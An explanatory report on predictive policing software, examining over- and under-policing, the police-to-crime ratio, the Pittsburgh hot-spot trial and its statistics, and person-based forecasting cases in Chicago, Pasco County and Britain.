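# Safeguards against over-policing and under-policing in crime prediction systems, and the evidence for them

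## What crime prediction systems do, and what over-policing and under-policing mean

A crime prediction system is software that uses past records to forecast where crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved, so that police can act beforehand. This practice, usually called predictive policing, took off in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on crime forecasts. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid seven police agencies to develop models. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, supporters hoped that an algorithm would find patterns that human analysts missed and would allocate officers more objectively than tradition or instinct.

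Crime prediction relies on a well-established finding in criminology that crime clusters. A small number of blocks and people account for much of a city's serious crime, so a police force that knows where the clusters are can concentrate its patrols there. But a forecast can lead the force to police one neighbourhood more than its crime problem warrants and to give another less protection than its residents need. Researchers and official bodies have proposed safeguards, such as testing models on several criteria, retraining them often, limiting patrol intensity and measuring side effects. Whether a safeguard works depends on how police turn forecasts into patrols, and on what counts as too much or too little policing.

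### From a crime record to an officer on the street

Suppose a burglar breaks into a house one night. The owner calls the police the next morning, and an officer records the type of offence, the address and the likely time in the force's database. This entry is a victim-reported crime, meaning an offence that police recorded because a victim or witness told them about it. If the owner had not called, the database would have no record of the burglary and the forecast would not change.

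The software then turns the database into a map. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, described how early products did this in a 2024 workshop whose proceedings include the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). One product, inspired by earthquake science, used calls for service and the type, time and place of past crimes, but not arrests, to map 500-by-500-foot boxes with a raised risk of a particular crime. Such a system scores every box on the grid for the coming shift or day, ranks the boxes, and sends the top of the list to the police. The length of the list should depend on staffing, because a force with six free patrol cars has little use for two hundred boxes.

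Officers receive the list as an order or a suggestion. In a trial in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, officers worked from daily "mission maps". According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, a crime analyst and an algorithm each drew up a map every day, and the two looked identical except for the position of the boxes. Such a box marks only a location, with no instructions about whom to look for or what to do on arrival.

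The same forecast can lead to very different policing, depending on the officer and the force. An officer may park a marked car at the corner for 15 minutes, walk the block and talk to shopkeepers, or stop and search young men on the pavement. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop that the police response matters even more than the analytics.

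A police patrol also changes the crime database. If a parked patrol car scares off a burglar, there is no burglary for a victim to report. If an officer searches a passer-by and finds drugs, the database gains an officer-discovered crime, an offence on record only because an officer came across it. The model then learns from the changed database. When patrols add records that lead to more patrols, they create a feedback loop.

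### Forecasts of places, forecasts of people

The burglary example involves a place-based forecast, which predicts which small areas will have more crime over the next day or week. A person-based forecast scores how likely a named individual is to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for instance, scored residents from 0 to 500.

Place-based systems look for hot spots, small areas with much more crime than their surroundings. Chronic hot spots last for years, often because something there, such as a bar that empties at two in the morning, keeps creating opportunities for crime. Others are temporary, as when a burglar breaks into several homes on one street and then moves on. Two common prediction methods treat chronic and temporary hot spots differently.

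The simpler method is a density map of past crime. The analyst takes, say, a year of burglaries and places a smooth mound over each address, highest at the address and fading to nothing some distance away. Adding up the mounds gives a surface whose peaks are the forecast hot spots. The main choice is how wide to make the mounds, since wide ones can merge across half a district and narrow ones leave isolated spikes over single houses. In the basic version, a burglary from eleven months ago counts as much as one from last night, so the map is good at showing chronic hot spots but slow to show temporary ones.

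PredPol, for years the most widely used commercial product in the United States, relied on a self-exciting model, in which each crime briefly raises the forecast nearby. Seismologists developed the original to forecast aftershocks. For a single box, a simple version is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day at time t, and μ is the box's steady background rate. The sum runs over the past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each adds an amount that starts at θω and decays at rate ω. θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off. Fuller versions spread part of the increase into neighbouring boxes.

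In an invented example, a quiet box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every fifty days, with θ set at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A burglary immediately doubles the forecast to 0.04. The forecast then falls to about 0.027 after ten days and 0.021 after thirty. A busier box with a steady rate of 0.03 and no recent burglary would rank below the quiet box for the first week and above it after that. The list of boxes therefore shifts from day to day, while the background term keeps chronic hot spots near the top. *Micro Places*, an entry in the research centre CEBCP's catalogue of policing studies, also describes the model as combining long-term fixed conditions with short-term changes in risk.

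There is evidence for the short-term part. Ratcliffe and a colleague found that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. Ferguson gave two explanations for property crime: the same group commits further offences, or the place has a weakness that invites them. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the model with police in Los Angeles and Kent, England, to learn whether patrols could disrupt moving hot spots. Several of them had a financial stake in PredPol.

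Other systems use more than crime records. One early product that Ferguson described added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and used machine learning to produce colour-coded zones. Risk terrain modelling starts from features of the physical environment, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and can flag a location before anyone has recorded a crime there. Adding inputs does not always make predictions much more accurate. Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which combining several kinds of data improved the predictions, although past crimes alone still did well.

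### What police use in 2026

PredPol grew out of a collaboration between the LAPD and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and later renamed itself Geolitica. The LAPD stopped using it in 2020, the same year Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the technology, still counted around 38 cities using PredPol in 2021, in a post that the research blog beSpacific quotes. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, began taking over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers, and announced that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, the other major American place-based product, in 2018.

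SoundThinking's current product is ResourceRouter. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes "AI-driven analysis" that directs officers to a location within their beat, with a timer that keeps them there for a short period, often 15 minutes. Supervisors can see in real time whether officers complete these patrols. SoundThinking (2025) announced in a press release that the number of ResourceRouter customers had more than doubled during 2024, but did not give the number. The annual report gives a total of about 319 customers across all of the company's products, most of which do not forecast crime. These documents therefore do not show how many police forces use forecasts to direct patrols.

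The vocabulary also makes these systems harder to count. SoundThinking markets ResourceRouter as "patrol operations" software, and several speakers at the National Academies workshop said that few people still use the term "predictive policing". The R Street Institute finds that stand-alone products have largely receded while their functions have moved into broader police technology, which vendors sell as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". A police force whose officers follow algorithmic patrol suggestions every shift may therefore honestly tell its city council that it does not use predictive policing. It would be more useful for the council to ask whether officers use any software that directs where they go or whom they stop.

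Person-based forecasting is also still in use. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime (summarised in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive). The Colombian National Police use a platform called IAPOL to produce weekly heat maps from historical records. Researchers in Colombia dispute whether such maps predict anything or only summarise the past, and the same dispute could arise over any density map. The answer matters little to residents of a marked area if police use the map to decide where to patrol.

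### Two meanings of over-policing

Over-policing means more police presence or enforcement than the crime problem of a place or group warrants. People use the term in two senses, and much of the argument about crime prediction comes from mixing them up.

In the first sense, an area is over-policed if its share of the city's patrols is larger than its share of the city's crime. Anyone with patrol logs and crime records can check this without judging how officers behaved.

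The second sense concerns the harm of unnecessary stops, searches, arrests and day-to-day control. Most of Ferguson's worries about the early systems were of this kind. He worried that forces would use data to justify over-policing disenfranchised areas, that money would go to watching communities instead of supporting them, and that police would use a "high-crime area" label as an excuse for more stops, eroding the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

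Whether an area is over-policed can depend on whether the test is its share of patrols or how officers treat people. A district could have 10% of a city's crime and 10% of its patrols, but if officers there needlessly search teenagers on their way home from school, the teenagers are over-policed. A shopping street with 10% of the crime and 20% of the patrols is over-policed by share, but few people there would complain if officers on foot chatted with stallholders and rarely stopped anyone. A limit on patrol minutes would not stop the searches of teenagers, and a rule against needless searches would not change the street's share of patrols.

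### Under-policing, and how one neighbourhood can suffer both

Under-policing means that a place or group gets less police protection or response than its crime problem warrants. Police may run few patrols, take hours to reach a caller, drop investigations early, or treat violence in some districts as normal.

More than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and over 90% were not white. Ratcliffe therefore saw forecasting as an opportunity for police to address violence in communities that had historically not been well served. Critics who discuss only surveillance tend to overlook this serious argument. The project failed to prevent repeat shootings, which Ratcliffe attributed mainly to the police having too few resources to act on the forecast.

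Crime prediction systems can also lead to under-policing of the crimes they don't cover. Early systems covered burglary and theft, and later versions added robbery, assault and gun crime. Ferguson knew of none that police used for fraud, white-collar crime or crimes within families. When a force moves officers towards the offences its software can forecast, the extra patrols don't help a woman whose husband beats her at home.

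One neighbourhood can have too much policing and too little at once. Suppose that officers make forty pedestrian stops a week along its main road. A resident of a side street comes home to a broken door, calls the police, waits four hours and never hears from a detective. The stops may partly explain the poor response, since an officer who is busy with a stop cannot answer a call. Over-policing and under-policing also reinforce each other. People who have been searched for no reason are less inclined to call the police or give evidence, so more crimes go unsolved, and residents conclude that officers come to control them and not to help. SoundThinking, which sells a product as the remedy, describes a similar cycle of underreporting, lack of response and mistrust in areas with a lot of gun violence. An average of "police activity" would hide both problems, because the frequent stops would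 offset the missing response.

### The police-to-crime ratio

When over-policing means that an area gets a larger share of patrols than of crime, it can be measured with the police-to-crime ratio, which is the area's share of patrols divided by its share of crime. The ratio is 1 when the two shares are equal, above 1 when the share of patrols is larger, and below 1 when it is smaller.

| Area | Share of patrols | Share of crime | Police-to-crime ratio |
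|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| District B | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Rest of the city | 75% | 80% | 0.94 |

Districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and A gets four times the patrols.

A system that sends officers to the top-ranked boxes will, by design, push the ratio of patrol share to crime share above 1 in those boxes. Suppose a force reserves a fifth of its patrol time for forecast boxes that contain 25% of the city's crime, and spreads the rest across the whole city in proportion to crime. The boxes then receive 40% of all patrol time, a ratio of 1.6, and everywhere else has a ratio of 0.8. A high ratio alone does not show over-policing, because hot spots policing deliberately concentrates patrols, and the R Street Institute credits it with one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology. But a high ratio is a reason to ask what the extra patrols achieve and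 what burdens they place on residents.

The ratio also has limits. It stays the same if a city doubles its police force and every district gets twice the patrols, although residents would notice the change. It gives a shoplifting and a murder equal weight unless the analyst adjusts for severity. It also makes no distinction between fifteen minutes of conversation and fifteen minutes of searches, so it cannot detect over-policing in the sense of harm.

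The weakest part of this ratio is its denominator, because nobody knows how much crime an area has. Police records contain only the crimes that someone reported or an officer found. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, and residents report 60 in the first and 30 in the second. A force that divides its burglary patrols according to its records will give two thirds to the first district and one third to the second. Each district's share of patrols divided by its share of recorded burglaries is then 1, but using the burglaries that actually happened, the ratio is 1.33 in the first district and 0.67 in the second.

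Some of the gaps may be very large. SoundThinking cites an analysis in which residents had not reported about 80% of the gunshots that its sensors detected. The figure comes from the vendor's own data and depends on the sensors correctly identifying gunshots. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the records mainly show where officers searched. Surveys about people's experience of crime pick up some of what police records miss, but they rely on memory and rarely include enough people to describe a single neighbourhood, let alone a 500-foot box. Anyone who publishes a police-to-crime ratio should therefore state which records they used to measure crime.

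## The published checklists and the Pittsburgh experiment behind one of them

A police force that wants to avoid over-policing and under-policing can start from published checklists. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) drew up a short one after a year-long field trial in Pittsburgh, which they describe in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*. Purves and Jenkins (2023) wrote a much longer one, mainly for the companies that build the software, in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*. The two lists agree on many points, but only the short one has its own field trial, so its authority depends on the results of that trial.

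### Six practices from Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill built the forecasts, ran the trial with the Pittsburgh Bureau of Police and then wrote down what they thought other cities should do. The main text of their paper has six practices:

- Use community-oriented patrols, in which officers are there to be seen and to talk with residents more than to make arrests.
- Pick a target crime and input data with as little bias as possible.
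- Vet the forecasting model regularly, and on several criteria.
- Disperse patrols geographically with a dynamic model, meaning one whose hot spots move as crime moves.
- Pay attention to scale and intensity, that is, how much of the city the programme covers and how much patrol each place gets.
- Forecast places, not people.

The supplement has a fuller list of nine practices. It lists the target crime and the input data separately, and it adds two practices about evaluation. One is to use a crossover design, in which areas alternate between having the patrols and not having them. The other is to measure the programme's impacts, ideally through an independent body. The main text omits both, although they are the ones a police force could use to check whether the rest are working.

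Geographic dispersion is hard to achieve with most forecasting models. They predict how many crimes each area will have, which keeps chronic hot spots at the top of the list even when the designers wanted to find temporary ones. Fitzpatrick and colleagues therefore used two methods. To find chronic hot spots, they averaged each area's serious violent crimes over the previous 12 months, which proved more accurate than the more complicated methods they tested. To find temporary ones, they trained a model to forecast how far crime in an area would rise above that area's normal level.

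In an invented example, a model expects 0.11 serious violent crimes next week at a street corner with a bar, where 0.10 is usual, and 0.05 on a side street, where 0.01 is usual. The corner ranks first by expected crime, but the side street ranks first by the rise above normal, which is 0.04 there and 0.01 at the corner. Patrols that follow the second ranking reach a street that a map of past crime would not show. The drawback of dispersing patrols this way is that less than half as much crime is expected on the side street as at the corner.

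### A longer list for developers

The philosophers Duncan Purves, of the University of Florida, and Ryan Jenkins, of California Polytechnic State University, turned the common criticisms of products such as PredPol and ResourceRouter into about 60 recommendations. The US National Science Foundation funded the work, which followed a two-day workshop in 2022. The recommendations start from their view that, to be legitimate, police must be competent, use means in proportion to the harm they prevent, enforce the law equally and keep the public's trust. They cover a product's training data, what officers see on screen, how they patrol and how the company that sells the product is managed. Purves and Jenkins assume that police will go on using forecasts, but they add that a force that cannot meet these standards may be wrong to adopt forecasting at all.

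The two lists largely agree on data and patrols. The Pittsburgh model used only 911 calls and crimes with victims, and Purves and Jenkins tell developers to leave out officer-discovered crime. Both lists favour spreading patrols across the city and having officers talk to people instead of stopping them. Both also recommend that someone outside the programme check it. The Pittsburgh list advises against person-based forecasts, which the longer framework does not cover.

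The longer framework also covers residents and patrol officers, whom the Pittsburgh list barely mentions. It recommends that residents have a say in which crimes the software forecasts. Police should also measure whether the system affects public trust, and change the system if trust falls. Officers should see a useful reason for each patrol, such as three recent burglaries at that time of day, and not just a warning of above-average crime. Standing orders should remind them that being in a high-risk zone does not by itself make a person suspicious.

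Purves and Jenkins also discuss commanders overriding the software by drawing extra boxes on the map. A commander may have a good reason, such as a festival missing from the model's data, but an officer could also leave a box over a block of flats for months to harass the tenants. Purves and Jenkins suggest requiring a senior officer's signature for these added boxes and marking them clearly in reports. The Pittsburgh list has no equivalent, so a force could follow all six of its practices and still have its patrols misdirected in this way.

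Other recommendations are weaker. One is to use leaderboards to reward officers for visiting a variety of areas, but Purves and Jenkins themselves warn that such contests can encourage officers to inflate their arrest numbers. Several others only ask developers or police to "consider" something, which is hard to enforce because an auditor can't check it the way they can check the logs to see whether patrol locations changed every day.

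The framework has few specific thresholds. Patrol recommendations should change at least daily, and officers should move on after 15 minutes, a limit taken from earlier research on patrol time. Developers are expected to set the other limits themselves, such as how much extra accuracy would justify a closer link between the forecasts and race. Pittsburgh's programme would not have met the daily rule, because its hot spots changed once a week. The trial also provides some figures, such as the share of the city that police patrolled, but the researchers did not compare different shares to find out where over-policing begins.

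The two documents differ most on experiments. Fitzpatrick and colleagues want trials built into the programme. Purves and Jenkins would like randomised trials in principle, but they argue that such a trial is an experiment on a community and would "certainly not pass" an ethics review. That claim is too strong, because police in Los Angeles and Philadelphia have taken part in randomised trials of forecasts, and Carnegie Mellon University, which ran the Pittsburgh project, states on its *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* web page that the work complied with all university research protocols. Residents of a control area also get the policing they would have had anyway. The objection does have force when nobody has told residents about the experiment, as was the case in Pittsburgh.

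Where a trial is impossible, Purves and Jenkins suggest that developers rely on methods that have worked elsewhere, such as short patrol visits. This is sensible but much less informative than a trial, because a system can combine several well-tested parts and still send officers to the wrong streets.

### How the Pittsburgh trial worked

The researchers divided the city into a grid of cells 500 feet on a side. Every week for 12 months, they gave the police 36 cells to patrol, about 0.5% of Pittsburgh's area. The patrols were meant to prevent homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, which the FBI groups as Part 1 violent crime. Police later told the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, an independent group hosted by the University of Pittsburgh, that each of the city's six police zones had been getting three chronic and three temporary hot spots.

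To test whether the patrols made a difference, the researchers split each zone into two halves with roughly the same area and amount of past violent crime. Each week, police received the hot spots for only one half. The model also picked hot spots in the other half, which the researchers withheld from police and used as controls. The halves swapped roles from week to week.

In this design, each half serves as its own comparison, so lasting differences in poverty, nightlife or street layout largely cancel out. Officers did not know where the control hot spots were, so they could not treat them differently. Separating the halves also kept most control hot spots away from the patrols, which might otherwise have reduced crime there too. When the halves swap, however, deterrence can linger for some days after officers leave. A control week that follows a patrol week may then have unusually little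 crime, which would make the trial underestimate the patrols' effect.

The control hot spots still had normal policing, including responses to 911 calls and some proactive patrols that commanders had planned. The trial therefore compared forecast-directed patrols with normal policing. Unlike the Los Angeles trial, it did not compare the model's hot spots with ones that a crime analyst had picked. Any fall in crime could have come from officers spending more time in high-crime areas, and a cheaper map might have worked just as well.

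Officers made the patrols when they had time between other duties. Over the year they carried out more than 24,000 patrols. The average hot spot received 35.5 minutes of patrol a day, in just under two visits of about 19 minutes each.

### A quarter less violent crime, give or take

The patrolled hot spots had 71 serious violent crimes over the year, 25.3% fewer than the 95 in the control hot spots. They also had 39.7% fewer victims who were African-American or from other non-white groups. This matters for under-policing because it suggests that the groups usually most exposed to violence shared in the protection. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring areas, and weak evidence that it fell there.

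These are small numbers for a whole city over a whole year, and rare events vary by chance. Under a Poisson model, the usual rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum. Here that is √(95 + 71), or about 13, and the gap is 24. If the patrols had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 6% of the time. The 95% range for the effect runs from a 45% reduction in crime to a 2% increase. Using the week-to-week variation in the trial's data gives almost the same result. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the reduction as statistically significant, but on this simple test it narrowly misses the conventional 5% threshold.

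The researchers' own estimates come from more complex statistical models, some of which include the dose, meaning the amount of patrol each hot spot received. The effect of dose is hard to interpret because the researchers did not control it. A night with several shootings leaves officers little time for hot spots, so low doses and high crime would go together even if patrols had no effect.

The supplement also has estimates without dose, which avoid this problem by comparing weeks with and without the programme. Their margins of error are much narrower than the simple count of 95 against 71 would give. But the estimates use 361,719 "cell-weeks" (one cell in one week), most of which had no crime, and only about 3,700 of them come from the hot spots in both halves. Ordinary cells hardly change from one week to the next, and a model that treats hot spots as equally steady will make the result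 look more certain than it is, so the simple count is the safer guide.

The patrols probably still reduced crime, since hot spots patrols have done so in many other trials, but the exact figure of 25% is unreliable. The patrol minutes add up to about 7,800 hours over the year, or more than 300 hours for each violent crime in the estimated reduction. Carnegie Mellon describes the project as free for the police because it used officers' spare time, but officers could have used that time for other work, such as following up burglaries.

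Temporary hot spots covered 9.0% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for chronic ones, so the dynamic model clearly did disperse patrols. Carnegie Mellon University reports that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local officials, presented the 34% as the result for hot spots in general, which makes the programme look better than it was. Temporary hot spots had less crime to begin with, so patrols there prevented fewer crimes in total than patrols in chronic ones. They must therefore account for fewer than 12 of the 24 crimes in the gap, and a percentage based on so few crimes could easily have been quite different.

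Foot patrols had a statistically significant effect, but car patrols did not. Officers chose for themselves whether to walk or drive, however, and they may have walked in mild weather, on busy shopping streets or on quiet shifts, any of which could affect crime. One result can also pass a significance test and another fail it when the two effects are not very different. Getting officers out of their cars may well be good advice, but this comparison doesn't establish that. Ratcliffe (2020) found that marked cars reduced property crime in a Philadelphia trial of predictive policing, although the small grid cells there also made it hard to reach statistical certainty.

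### Did the patrols amount to over-policing?

Officers made four arrests in more than 24,000 hot spot patrols. Carnegie Mellon's page also gives four arrests, but in 20,000 patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of over-policing arrests, of minority residents or anyone else. So few arrests are evidence against one common fear, that police would use forecasts to justify arresting large numbers of people.

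However, an arrest count leaves out needless stops and searches, which are also over-policing. The paper has no figures for either, or for what residents thought of the patrols. The average control hot spot had about one serious violent crime every 20 weeks, so in most weeks officers were visiting a place where no serious violent crime would have happened without them. How much of a burden these visits were depends on what the officers did there, which the published results do not show.

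The people who built the model also evaluated it, and the Task Force knew of no external review. It also found no effort to consult or inform the public before the system went into use. Several members found the results compelling and thought the model was probably better than the human judgement it supplemented, while others had serious concerns about the data. They all agreed that the secrecy was reason enough to suspend the programme.

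The project had already ended by then, in December 2019, and the following summer the mayor, Bill Peduto, confirmed that the city had no plans to restart it. According to Route Fifty, he shared concerns that predictive policing could worsen racial inequities, and he suggested sending social workers or outreach teams to the hot spots instead. The city later restricted the technology by ordinance, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. The programme lost its political support despite falling crime and almost no arrests. Its designers had followed their own advice on data and patrols, but had not brought in the independent evaluator that their supplement recommends.

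### No repeat of the trial, and mixed results nearby

Nobody appears to have repeated the Pittsburgh experiment. The paper is still in its first version, from November 2020. A New York University faculty page lists it under the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, but there is no sign that the journal published it.

The closest test of the temporary hot spot idea is a randomised trial by Santos (2020), in which police responded to short-lived clusters of property crime, while control clusters received no such response. The effects were larger than in most hot spots studies, which Santos attributed partly to how the trial defined its clusters and partly to how systematically police responded. The trial supports the general idea that police can act on a short-lived rise in crime before it ends, but it does not show that the same approach works for shootings and robberies, or that Pittsburgh's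 forecasting model is a good way to find them.

A trial by Schaefer and colleagues (2019), described by CEBCP, found no evidence of an effect on crime. Officers were supposed to visit city and suburban hot spots every two to three hours and stay for 12 to 15 minutes, but they made fewer visits than planned, down to 1.6 a day in the final month. The missed visits alone may not explain the result, because Pittsburgh's hot spots had only slightly more visits, although each one lasted longer. The difference between the two studies could mean that the extra minutes matter a great deal, that the cities differed in some other way, or that chance played a part in one of the results.

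### Which practices did the trial test?

Even if the entire reduction in Pittsburgh was real, it would not show that every practice on the list helped, because the researchers switched the programme on and off only as a whole.

| Practice | What varied during the trial |
|---|---|
| Community-oriented patrols | Foot or car, as officers chose |
| Minimally biased target and data | Nothing |
| Regular vetting on several criteria | Nothing on the street; the researchers compared ten models on past data |
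| Geographic dispersion | Chronic and temporary hot spots, side by side |
| Scale and intensity | Minutes of patrol, as officers' time allowed |
| Places rather than people | Nothing |

The comparison of chronic and temporary hot spots comes closest to a separate test, because each type had its own controls. But police patrolled both types, so the comparison does not show what would have happened if they had spent all their time on one or the other, which a chief with few officers would want to know.

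It is therefore useful to grade the evidence for each safeguard separately. The strongest evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers choose which places or weeks get a measure and compare them with similar ones that do not. The next strongest comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes policing in one place but not another, for reasons that have little to do with crime there. For example, a budget cut might close one police station but not a neighbouring one.

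The next grade down is a simulation, in which researchers run a model on an artificial city, or a test of the model on old records. Either can show which boxes the model would have picked, but not how burglars, residents or officers would have reacted. The lowest grade is argument alone, where someone has given reasons for the safeguard, perhaps very good ones, but nobody has tested it.

CEBCP rates policing studies for rigour and puts the Schaefer trial in its top category, "very rigorous". That rating applies to the whole study, but a single paper can support one claim with an experiment and another with reasoning alone. The evidence for the Pittsburgh package as a whole is a field experiment, while the advice to vet models on several criteria rests on a test on past data. As far as this trial goes, only argument supports choosing less biased records and forecasting places instead of people.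 The preference for foot patrols has slightly more support, but officers chose for themselves whether to patrol on foot, so that evidence does not amount to a natural experiment.

A grade also doesn't measure how precise a result is. The Pittsburgh trial has the best type of design but had only 166 crimes to analyse, and a natural experiment with thousands of crimes might answer a question that the trial could not. A grade applies only to the programme that was tested. If a city copied Pittsburgh's model but told its officers to stop and search people in the hot spots, the Pittsburgh results would not be evidence that its patrols were safe.

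## Deciding whether to forecast places or people

Fitzpatrick and colleagues advise police to forecast places rather than people. A police force has to make this choice before acting on their other advice, because it determines which records the software needs and what officers can do with the forecasts. Officers can respond to a forecast about a place by patrolling it, but to act on a forecast about a person they have to visit, watch, stop or help that person. The Pittsburgh trial did not test this advice, but the experience of other police forces that have used person-based forecasts provides some evidence.

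### The argument for places

A place-based forecast flags an area for a shift or a week and leaves nothing on the records of the people who live there. A person-based score stays attached to someone, so an officer who looks him up for another reason may see it and treat him as dangerous.

Patrols can also prevent crime without officers stopping or questioning anyone. A burglar who sees a marked car may go home. Pittsburgh's hot spot patrols led to almost no arrests. Deterring a named person from a distance is much harder, so person-based forecasts usually lead to an officer visiting someone at home or stopping their car.

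Mistakes also do less damage when their effects are spread over many people. If the software wrongly picks a block with 300 residents, they get a patrol car on the corner for 15 minutes, whereas a man it wrongly picks gets every visit, along with his family. This advantage depends on light patrols, because if officers search ten people on the wrongly chosen block, the mistake harms ten people instead of one.

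### Segregated cities and "high-risk" areas

In a segregated city, a place can stand in for race. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, one 90% Black and 10% white, the other the reverse. If police use a model with no data on race and its forecasts lead them to send 80% of patrols to the first district, a Black resident's district gets 74% of the city's patrols on average and a white resident's gets 26%. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the two averages would be equal.

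Whether this is over-policing depends on how much crime each district has. *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness* (Hung and Yen, 2023) cites research on murders in Chicago between 1965 and 2020 that closely links violence to racial and economic segregation. Murder rates for Black residents of majority-Black neighbourhoods were similar to the rates for Black residents overall, but the rates for those living elsewhere were very different. The danger therefore depends heavily on the neighbourhood, which is a reason to send protection to the more dangerous ones. But if the patrols are excessive or aggressive, Black residents will bear most of the harm.

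Ferguson's worry about "high-crime area" labels applies here too. US law requires officers to have reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, before they stop someone, and such a label could lead them to stop people without it. The R Street Institute notes that a federal appeals court has already considered a stop that followed from a forecast, in *United States v. Curry*.

Walking through a block that the software has flagged is poor grounds for suspecting anyone. Suppose one in 10,000 people who walk through an ordinary block intends to burgle a house, and the software correctly flags a block where the rate is five times as high. Of every 10,000 people who walk through the flagged block, 9,995 have no such plan.

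### Chicago's list

Neither objection shows that forecasting people would be better. Chicago's police tried it from 2012 with the Strategic Subject List, which they later developed into the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. Both predicted who would become a "party to violence". According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), that meant the victim or the offender in a shooting. The scores were hard to act on because the same score could belong to a likely victim, who needs protection, or a likely gunman, who may need watching.

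According to Hung and Yen, the system scored everyone whom police had arrested at least once in the previous four years. The later model's inputs included how often someone had been shot, their age at their latest arrest, the trend in their arrests, and arrests for violence or illegal weapons, but not race or gender. An arrest counted even if it was for speeding or led to no conviction. Although the system was meant partly to protect victims, it gave no score to people who had been shot but not arrested.

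The highest scores did contain useful information. The Illinois Institute of Technology, which developed the model with the police, reported that about one in three people with the highest scores would be involved in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. The police put the risk for residents with no arrests in four years at about one in 2,300, but that figure covers only shooting victims, so the two are not directly comparable. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2019 that interventions with the roughly 10,000 people in the highest risk categories could prevent about a quarter of Chicago's shootings, though that depends on the interventions working.

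RAND's evaluation of the first version of the list found no reduction in gun violence, according to the R Street Institute's summary. People on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. They received more enforcement without more protection, so the same people were both over-policed and under-policed.

The main intervention was the "custom notification", a visit from police and outreach workers to people at high risk. In 2016 police attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558, and only 26 people attended a call-in meeting. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the scores also appeared in arrest records and helped police choose people for targeted busts. Police arrested 280 people with scores in four gang raids in 2016, although Hung and Yen point out that they were not arrested for being on the list.

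About 56% of Black men in their twenties had a score, and 85% of the people with the highest score were Black men. Black men made up about 15% of the city's population and 72% of its homicide victims in 2017, so even a perfectly accurate list of likely victims would have consisted mostly of Black men. It is unclear from these figures how much of the remaining gap came from real differences in risk and how much from police arresting Black men more readily. Forecasting people still produced the racial disparity that critics find in forecasts of places.

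In January 2020 the Inspector General published *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models*, which criticised unreliable scores, poor training of officers and a lack of controls. Federal grants had contributed $3.8 million to the models. Every sworn officer could see the scores, but the department had no procedure for supervisors to check how officers used them.

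The R Street Institute attributes the closure to the Inspector General's criticisms. The timing suggests that funding mattered at least as much. The Daily Herald reported that the department said in August 2019 it would stop when its federal grant ran out a month later. The programme officially ended on 1 November, before the advisory came out.

### Los Angeles and Pasco County

The LAPD shut down LASER, its person-focused programme, in 2019. A year later it also dropped PredPol, which forecast places, after its inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Because the department abandoned both kinds of forecast, its experience gives little reason to choose places over people.

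The clearest example of harm comes from Pasco County, Florida. From 2011 the sheriff's office used an algorithm to flag residents, including children, as likely future offenders. Deputies then made thousands of "prolific offender" checks on these residents and their families, often at night. Former deputies said their leaders told them to keep up the pressure until people moved away or sued. Some sued, and in 2024 the office paid four residents $105,000, admitted violating constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

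Police can also reduce violence by working with named people. In focused deterrence, they identify those at highest risk, warn them directly and offer them social services and community support. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most programmes clearly reduced violence. This is good evidence for combining warnings with support, but it does not show that a computer score is a good way to choose who receives them.

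### Convicted people in Britain, drivers in the United States

In 2025, Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* published documents that revealed a British project to predict who would kill. The documents mentioned "future operationalisation" and a police data-sharing agreement covering between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The Ministry of Justice (2023), replying to a *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, had described the project as research that would not affect any individual and said it had no plans to give the predictions to police.

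*Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) covers 274,811 people who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. Over the next nine years, 4.2% of them were convicted of serious non-sexual violence. When a predictive model was tested on records that had not been used to build it, 18% of the men it flagged went on to offend in this way, four times the rate for all men in the study. The figure for flagged women was 4.5%, or one in 22, although the report's text gives one in 15.

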